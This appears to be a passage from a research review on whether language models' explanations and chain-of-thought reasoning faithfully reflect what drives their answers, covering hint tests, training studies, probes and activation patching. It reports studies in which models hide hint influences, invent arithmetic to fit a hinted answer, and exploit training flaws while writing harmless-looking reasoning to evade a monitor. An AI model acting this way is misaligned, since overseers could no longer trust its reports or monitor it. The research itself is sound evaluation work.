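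Mayne and colleagues took real records from public datasets and turned them into sentences, which avoids the odd sentences that random insertions can produce. The seven datasets cover three medical conditions, income, employees leaving a company, a bank's marketing campaign and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each supplied 1,000 pairs of questions. The researchers tested 18 models and averaged the results over five predictors.

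The simplest measure is the difference in accuracy with and without the explanation. Because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, they also calculate the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For the largest Qwen 3 model, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. The gain, 10.3 percentage points before rounding, is 35.6% of the 28.8 points possible.

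Explanations helped for all 18 models. The absolute gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and the normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Size had a mixed effect:

| Model family | Normalised gain, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion) | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, 5.2) | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
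| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 30.8%, 28.4% |

Very small models gave less helpful explanations, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. The highest gain came from a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters. Having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reason for longer made little or no difference.

Some explanations fail in ways that the averages don't show. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, and report rates between 5.8% and 15.1% for ten of the models. The label may be too strong, because the count includes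 cases that the predictors would also have got wrong without the explanation.

### What else could improve the predictions

If faithful explanations improve prediction, it does not follow that explanations that improve prediction are faithful. Some other kind of information could be responsible.

The gain here cannot come from explanations leaking the answer, as may have happened in Sun and colleagues' experiment with highlights. The predictors already have the original answer and were not trained on the explanations.

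A more serious possibility is that any sensible explanation would help. An explanation that links chest pain to heart disease points the predictor to medically relevant features, which most models probably use. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a higher normalised gain in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, for example, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Across the five families, borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the models' own.

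So about nine-tenths of the gain requires no access to the process that produced the answer. An explanation taken from another model may still be accurate, since models trained on similar text may rely on similar features. If so, a model could explain its own answer just as accurately by describing what any competent model would do.

Mayne and colleagues take the remaining tenth as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and it also appears in the Gemma models, which write no separate reasoning before they answer. This is good evidence that an explanation contains something specific to the model that wrote it, which could be knowledge of how the model reached this answer or just the model's general opinions. If a model gives unusual weight to age whenever it discusses heart disease, its explanation may show this even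 if the model has no access to its own computation.

Part of the gain also comes from correcting a bias in the predictors, which too often predicted that the answer would change when they had no explanations. When the first model gave the same answer again, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. For the predictor with the strongest bias, these errors fell by 18.4 points, while overall accuracy rose by 11.9 points. If about two-thirds of the answers stayed the same, the drop in these errors would account for the entire gain. The two best predictors, which had the weakest bias, gained only about 5 points. A predictor might have learned from the explanations which features mattered, or only that the first model was unlikely to change its answer.

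The gains were smallest when the input was ordinary language. Mayne and colleagues also tested their method on BBQ, a set of short written scenarios that tests for social stereotypes. The normalised gain was 9.4% for the largest Qwen 3 model and 2.9% for the largest Gemma 3 model, compared with about 35% for both on the main datasets. Explanations also helped little on the moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, and they made predictions worse for all the Gemma models. The headline figures therefore apply mainly to decisions based on a short list of features, which are easy to name in an explanation. Whether people can use explanations to predict a model is a separate question.

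### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Researchers can train models to do well on any of these tests, but a model that improves on one may not improve on another. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, scored models' explanations with two other faithfulness measures and found that the two can give substantially different results.

Admoni and colleagues trained language models to write more self-consistent explanations. To make the calculation faster, they replaced the Shapley values in CC-SHAP with LIME scores or integrated gradients, and they compared how the scores for the answer and for the explanation rank the input words. They had two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, write five explanations for each answer, then trained the models to prefer the most self-consistent explanation over the least self-consistent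 one. On ECQA, the larger model's average rank correlation under LIME rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and on a set of easy science questions it rose from 0.12 to 0.15. Accuracy barely changed. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the best explanations, the correlation on ECQA fell to 0.11. On a Qwen model, the preference training had almost no effect.

Models trained on one set of questions also improved on two others, by 10% to 14% relative to their starting scores. But the gains largely disappeared when the researchers measured self-consistency with a different attribution method. Admoni and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different notion of importance. In their data, however, LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same explanation as the best of five only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. This suggests a less favourable reading, that improvement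 on one method is weak evidence of greater faithfulness.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) studied much simpler explanations. They found the one word in each text whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's answer, and trained two Tulu 2 models to name that word, blank it out or replace it. An explanation passed if the corresponding edit changed the answer. After training, pass rates rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation. With the larger model on sentiment analysis, for example, the rate for naming the word rose from 14% to 26%. On unseen tasks, only the explanations that named words improved reliably. The study shows that models can learn to identify influential words, but none of its explanations gives a reason in sentences.

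Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained directly on free-text explanations with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The model received a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that had not. Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so mentioning all of them or none would earn only half of the possible reward. Some insertions were random words, and others were hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A."

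Two models with 8 billion parameters had phi-CCT scores near zero before training. After training, Llama scored 0.54 and Qwen 0.40 on random words, and 0.66 and 0.61 on hints. The models also did well on datasets not seen in training, scoring up to 0.69. The explanations became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion, but the models did not start copying more of the prompt.

These are the largest gains in any of the three training studies, but there are two reasons for caution. Cheah and colleagues report the same scores on hints for a separate experiment, in which models only had to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one set of figures may be a mistake. They also determined which insertions mattered by running the models before training. Training may have changed the models' answers, and Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of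 the gain may come from answers that changed to match the old labels.

The training also mostly did not transfer between types of insertion. Llama scored 0.18 on hints after training on random words only, but training on hints did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A developer who wants a model to disclose a particular influence would probably have to train it on that influence, and so would need to know about the influence in advance.

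## Experiments on chain-of-thought reasoning

Researchers ask whether a chain of thought causes the model's answer and whether it mentions everything else that did. The results can differ, because a chain of thought can influence the answer and still omit other causes.

Suppose the prompt about the Harwick Bridge also contains the note "A local historian says this claim is true." Because of the note, one model writes that the railway line may have been laid but never used, and concludes that no train crossed the bridge. If a researcher deleted that step, the verdict would go back to "refuted", so the reasoning caused the verdict, although it does not mention the note. Another model writes, "The evidence mentions a railway line, but I will go with the historian." This reasoning discloses the note's influence but had no effect on the verdict, because the model would have given the same one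 without writing anything.

### Hints that change the answer

The hint test measures whether a model's written reasoning discloses a hint that influenced its answer. A researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably changed its answer. The score is the share of these switches in which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

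Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin's team rearranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and justified whichever option they had picked.

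Those models are long out of date, and in 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write at length before they answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Chua and Evans, also in 2025, found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without that training.

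Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They had between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions, 300 from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and 198 from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), once without a hint and once with each of six hints. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. Five of the hints added text to the prompt:

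| What the prompt added | Answers that switched | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag gives this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

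Across all 10,276 switches, the rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size. The sixth hint only moved the target option to position A. It changed 186 answers, and Young left it out of these rates.

Some of the switches to the hinted option may be due to chance. Any extra text can change a model's answer when its confidence is low, and about one in three random switches would land on the hinted option. Chance matters most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed the answer in only 11% of runs, compared with 54% for the stolen answer key. The hint did not cause these chance switches, so 35.5% may underestimate how often the reasoning acknowledges a hint that did change the answer.

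Still, the models seem to mention some kinds of influence more readily than others. Young points out that they acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that comments on suspicious material may therefore do well on many hint tests and still omit ordinary influences.

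DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests three reasons: the hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Judges can also disagree about the same transcripts. Reported rates for this one model include 39%, 59% and 74.8%, so a single figure from a hint test is hard to interpret without knowing which hints and judge were used.

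What users learn also depends on which text they can see. Reasoning models write their reasoning separately from their final answers, and some products show only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used none of them in its 819 final answers. The search was crude, since it counted common words such as "source" and "evaluation", but the gap is large enough that an auditor who reads only final answers will probably miss most of the acknowledgements.

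### Cues that arrive through tools

In most hint tests, the hint is in the user's message. A model working as an agent also reads emails, files and web pages, which it receives as tool results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the location affects faithfulness. They wrote 5,000 prompts with a cue about someone's preferences and 100 without one. In one scenario, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals a liberal or conservative outlook. Some cues stated the preference in a summary, while others required the model to infer it from raw material such as Slack messages or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as a tool result.

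Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. They counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue. Their measure is stricter than the usual one because it requires the reasoning to include an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, not just a remark that the user seems conservative.

All 15 models stated this decision more often when the cue was in the user's message than when it was in a tool result, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it more often for summaries than for raw material. Instructions did not reliably narrow the gap between message and tool result. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed it in seven of them, and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed it by at most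 7 points.

The agreement between 15 models is strong evidence that location matters, but coincidence could explain some of the gap. Depending on the condition, between 43% and 58% of the answers took the side that the cue favoured. Each preference has only two sides, so some answers probably matched the cue without being influenced by it, which left the model with no influence to report. If models are less influenced by cues in tool results, these coincidences would make up a larger share of the matching answers there and widen the gap.

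### Changing the written reasoning

To find out whether reasoning causes an answer, researchers alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues tried four alterations in 2023:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer at once. If a model gives the same answer after two of its six steps, the other four probably made no difference.
- They inserted a mistake into a step. A model that relies on the step should then reach a different answer.
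- They paraphrased the text. If the answer stays the same, it does not depend on the exact wording.
- They replaced the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots, which gives the model extra computation but no content.

The effects varied considerably between tasks. Filler is a useful comparison because a model can benefit from writing more text even if the text is meaningless. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which filler enabled models to solve problems they had failed to solve without it. So if a model becomes more accurate when it writes out its reasoning, that does not prove that it uses the content of that reasoning.

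An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored a deleted step. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still answers that the square root of 144 is 12 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may have used the step when it was there and recalled the answer from memory when it wasn't, just as a classifier can rely on "tedious" when a tester deletes "dreadful". When the answer does change, the cause may be that the edited reasoning is out-of-distribution, like a sentence with missing words.

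Tutek and colleagues (2025) change the model rather than the text of its reasoning. Their procedure, as described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), adjusts the model's weights to remove the content of one reasoning step while limiting other changes. The model then answers the question without writing any reasoning. If the answer differs from its original one, the step counts as faithful, and the whole chain of thought counts as faithful if any step does. The test covers only questions that the model originally answered the same way with and without reasoning.

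This test shows whether the knowledge behind a reasoning step supports the answer. Because the model writes no reasoning in either run, the test cannot show whether writing the step down had any effect. Longer reasoning is also more likely to pass, since each extra step gives it another chance.

### Easy and difficult tasks

How much a model relies on its reasoning may depend on how hard it finds the task. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The model could silently return to the correct reasoning, point out the mistake and fix it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives the share of continuations that followed the mistake:

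| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Without interference, Gemma answered 86.5% of the maths questions correctly, 74.8% of the exam questions and 57.9% of the hard reasoning questions. It therefore followed mistakes more often on the tasks it found harder. The clearest evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of mistake stayed the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of mistakes in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

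The datasets are harder to compare with each other, because the mistakes in the maths questions were wrong numbers or operators and those elsewhere were misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore also tested the missing combinations. On Gemma, misleading statements in the maths questions succeeded 6.5% of the time, and wrong numbers in a difficult arithmetic task 64.5% of the time. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and only 0.8% to the type of mistake. But the type of mistake mattered a great deal in the difficult arithmetic task, where misleading statements succeeded only 18.6% of the time.

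The rates for hard tasks may also be too high. Two people checked 500 continuations. In the randomly chosen part of that sample, they found that Gemma had followed the mistake in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found rates of 15% for exam questions and 0% for maths, so the trend remains but is weaker. It does not hold for the DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason and followed few mistakes on any task. All three models are small by current standards.

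Jia and Mu conclude that when a model recovers from a mistake, the written reasoning did not determine its answer. This conclusion is too strong, because the model keeps writing after the mistake, and the new steps may lead it back to the correct answer. A recovery shows that the model did not depend on the altered step, but it could still depend on the other steps.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, examine how steps depend on one another. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that it logically needs. They then measure how much information the model draws from the needed steps (D₂) and how much more it draws from the others (D₁):

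unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

The score is high when a step follows logically from step 3 but the model's choice of it depended mostly on step 1. On math problems and questions that combine several facts, models were less certain of answers that had more unfaithful reasoning behind them. But the score had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was correct, so checking answers is a poor way to check reasoning. The score also takes the prompt as given, so a hint in the prompt could steer every step without raising it.

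### Contradictions under ordinary prompts

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning under ordinary prompts, without inserted mistakes or planted hints. In one pattern, the model makes an error and later corrects it without comment. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 but later uses the correct length, 13, to work out the perimeter. The final answer is right, but anyone who followed the written steps would get a different one. On difficult competition problems, models sometimes made illogical leaps and still reached the correct solution.

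A careful reader can spot such contradictions without access to the model. Shortcuts are harder to detect, because a model can reach an answer by recalling it or matching a pattern and still write a coherent argument for it.

### The case against chain of thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not explain an answer unless someone has verified it by other means. They set four conditions: the steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning and not on a hidden cause, the reasoning must disclose all the critical causes, and it must be sound. They do not require the reasoning to report every internal computation.

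Soundness does not belong among the four conditions that Barez and colleagues call necessary. They acknowledge that a model may reason incorrectly, and an accurate report of bad reasoning would contain the errors. The argument is stronger without soundness, since the evidence from hint tests concerns the other three conditions.

They also give a reason to expect the problem to last. Language models do many computations at once, while text describes one thing at a time, so it can describe only some of them. This explains why written reasoning is incomplete, but not why a model would leave out what changed its answer when one short sentence would be enough to mention it.

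Barez and colleagues examined whether researchers rely on unverified reasoning by having GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a claim about safety depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous robots (14 of 37). The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4o saw only excerpts of each paper and the medical and robotics groups are small. Even a much lower figure would mean that many published methods rely on an untested assumption.

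### Omissions and falsehoods

Zaman and Srivastava replied to an earlier version of the paper, which appeared in 2025. They argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since any explanation short enough to read has to leave something out, and leaving something out doesn't make it false.

They first ran the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that at least 80% of the switched answers came with reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint. They then applied two other tests to the same reasoning. When they replaced it with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the texts they could evaluate passed the test by Tutek and colleagues. These results are compatible with those of the hint test, because neither of the other tests measures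 whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Next, they had the models answer each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k texts mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of texts in which the model followed the hint, c is how many of them mention it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance reached almost 90% for the Gemma model with 16 texts but stayed below 50% for the Llama models. With less noticeable hints, it barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that much apparent unfaithfulness is due to limited space.

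This is weak evidence because, if any text mentions the hint, the chance of finding a mention necessarily rises with the number of texts, k. When 10 of 100 texts mention it, the formula gives 10% for one text and 84% for 16. The experiment also produced more texts rather than longer ones, so it did not test whether the models lacked space. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. The judge was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were genuine according to the researchers' own annotations, and one false report among 16 texts is enough to count as a success. In practice, a rejected loan applicant normally receives only one explanation.

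Their third experiment is much more convincing. It separates the effect of a hint into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through the written reasoning. If p is the probability of the hinted option, then

direct effect = p(prompt with hint, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, reasoning written under the hint) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)

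Suppose p is 0.10 with the original prompt and reasoning. Adding only the hint raises it to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Keeping the original prompt but inserting the reasoning that the model wrote under the hint raises it to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was positive for all three small models on every task, although the reasoning did not mention the professor. Results for two larger models were more mixed, and in one of them the reasoning written under a metadata hint made the hinted option less likely.

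The experiment shows that reasoning can help produce an answer even when it omits the hint, so it isn't always a justification added after the decision. But the reader still doesn't learn of the hint's influence. In the bridge example, the reader sees an argument about an unused railway line but no mention of the historian's note that prompted it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, examined the internal states of five models and similarly found that some concepts that affected the answer did not appear in the written reasoning.

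### Which claims conflict

The two groups of researchers agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful, and they recommend combining it with other methods. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning can be informative even when it is incomplete, and they want people to keep using it for communication and monitoring.

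Researchers disagree about whether reasoning is faithful if it leaves out a decisive influence. The hint test selects cases in which the hint changed the answer, so the hint is a critical cause. Barez and colleagues count its omission as a failure, while Zaman and Srivastava would call the same text incomplete. The stricter standard is more useful for accountability, because someone who contests a decision needs to know what would have changed it. A text that omits this is inadequate whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete.

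They also disagree about why models omit hints, which better evidence could settle. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and invented arithmetic that led to it. Its text is a false account of how it found the answer, as well as an incomplete one. Hint tests cannot show how common such cases are, because they record only whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong options, so reasoning that defends one of them without citing the hint must contain a mistake or an unsupported step. But the model could really have followed a mistaken step, such as an error about chemistry.

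The claim that incomplete reasoning can be informative is easiest to defend for monitoring, which requires only some sign of a problem, not a full account. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which written reasoning revealed that models were exploiting flaws in their training tasks to earn reward. When the researchers then rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to the monitor, the models learned to write such reasoning and continued to cheat.

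Gema and colleagues tested how much access to a model's reasoning helps a monitor detect when an answer follows someone's preference. For GPT-4o-mini, access helped regardless of where the cue appeared. For the newer GPT-5.6-Luna, it made a detectable difference only when the cue was in the user's message. The models had disclosed cues in their reasoning least often when the cues were in tool results, where agents get much of their information.

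## Experiments that change a model's internal states

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer, but the influence must have passed through the model's internal states. At each layer, a language model holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every word piece it has read. The smaller version of BERT uses 768 numbers per vector, and current models use thousands. Researchers with access to these vectors can read them. They can also delete part of a vector's content, or replace the vector, and see whether the output changes.

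### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's vectors. To find out whether a model represents parts of speech, a researcher runs the model on sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, verb and so on. The researcher saves the vector for each word and trains the probe to predict the word's label from it. Training the probe does not change the language model. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain enough information to predict parts of speech.

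However, the probe may have learned the task by itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb by memorising it, without using anything the model represents about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always be a preposition. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They then calculated

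selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random one

Their experiments used ELMo, a recurrent language model released shortly before BERT. The probes had two tasks: predicting each word's part of speech and finding its grammatical head, the word it depends on. In the table, "simple" probes have no hidden layer and "complex" probes have one.

| Task and probe | Real task | Random task | Selectivity |
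|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, simple | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, complex | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Grammatical head, simple | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical head, complex | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The two part-of-speech probes are about equally accurate, but the complex one also learned the meaningless labels almost perfectly, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On grammatical heads, the complex probe did slightly better on random rules than on real grammar. Considering selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. The simple part-of-speech probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 and 31.4), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

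*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the model reached 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the study, although another of the study's tests had ranked it as the most selective. It probably scored well on random labels because the model's vectors identify the word, which is all a control task requires. Low selectivity is therefore a good reason to distrust a probe's accuracy,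 but it doesn't prove that the model lacks the property being tested.

High selectivity doesn't show that the model uses the property either. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode linguistic features that are irrelevant to the labels they have to predict.

### Removing a property

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the model's vectors and check whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions in the vectors that the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

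With its vectors intact, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. The task was easy because the input included the word itself.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words predicted after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
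| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify the start and end of phrases much better than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time. Yet removing this information didn't make BERT's predictions worse. Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the effect of removing the property, but they compared only six properties, so the phrase-boundary result is better evidence. Phrase boundaries may still matter a little in other conditions. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to between 56% and 57%, slightly more than random removal did.

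The largest drops in the table are the least reliable. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions, which left little information of any kind. Deleting random directions instead did almost as much damage.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original removal method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used those two. They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection compares the average vector for each label with the average for all the others and deletes only one direction per label. LEACE also deletes few directions and provably removes everything a linear probe could find.

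With these methods, random deletion had almost no effect, but targeted deletion still lowered accuracy. Removing grammatical relations lowered it from 94% to 79% with mean projection and 87% with LEACE. Removing detailed parts of speech lowered it to 65% and 71%, respectively. BERT does seem to use grammatical information to predict words, but removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original study. The smaller figures could be underestimates, because all these methods remove only what a linear probe can detect, and BERT may also represent grammar in other ways. Incomplete removal is also a problem when researchers use these methods to reduce bias in models.

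### Activation patching

Activation patching changes one internal state at a time, by copying it from one run of the model into another, whereas deleting a property changes every vector at once. Suppose a fact-checking model receives the claim that the Harwick Bridge never carried trains. The score is how strongly the model favours "refuted" over "supported", and all the numbers are invented.

1. In the clean run, the evidence mentions "a single railway line". The researcher saves the model's internal states. The score is 4.
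2. In the corrupted run, the evidence mentions "a single cycle lane" instead. The score is 0, so the model favours neither verdict.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted evidence again, but the researcher overwrites one state with the saved one, for example the vector for the last word of the changed phrase at layer 10. The score is 3.

The share of the effect restored is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75%

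The researcher repeats the third step for other words and layers to map where the information about the railway passes through the model.

The shares on such a map do not have to add up to 100%. If the same information passes through layer 10 and then layer 11, copying either state might restore 75%. A high share also doesn't show that the model needs that state. To test this, the researcher can copy the corrupted state into the clean run. If the score stays at 4, the information must also reach the verdict by another route.

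The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. If the model had answered "refuted" only because the claim contained "never", both runs would score 4, because both prompts contain that word, and there would be no effect to restore. The researcher would learn that the railway line didn't matter, but would have to change "never" to find the shortcut. Like hint tests, activation patching detects only the influences that somebody thought of testing.

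Researchers sometimes combine patching with probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to predict which states from a chain of thought would lead to the right answer when copied. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The real probes had therefore detected something about the states besides their position.

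### Circuits and sparse features

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers believe performs a particular task. In a 2022 paper, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

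In this literature, a circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model when researchers disable everything else. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of GPT-2's preference for the correct name. This definition of faithfulness is narrower than the usual one because it compares only outputs. Still, a circuit consists of the model's own parts, which makes it better evidence about the model's reasoning than a separate model that copies its predictions.

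A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. They can set the other parts' outputs to zero, replace them with an average over many prompts, or replace them with the outputs from a corrupted prompt. Suppose the whole model scores 4 on a task. The circuit might score 3.6 when the other parts have average outputs and 1 when their outputs are zero, so it would be 90% faithful by one method and 25% by the other. An average preserves whatever the prompts have in common, such as the information that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that published faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to such choices. A percentage therefore means little unless the researchers report how they replaced the other parts' outputs.

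Attention heads and individual neurons are also awkward units for an explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that learn to rewrite a model's vector h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction and each a is the strength of that direction. Training keeps almost all the strengths at zero for any given word. The directions, called sparse features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers label them by reading the texts in which they are strongest, and the labels can be wrong. An attribution graph shows which features affected which others as the model produced one output.

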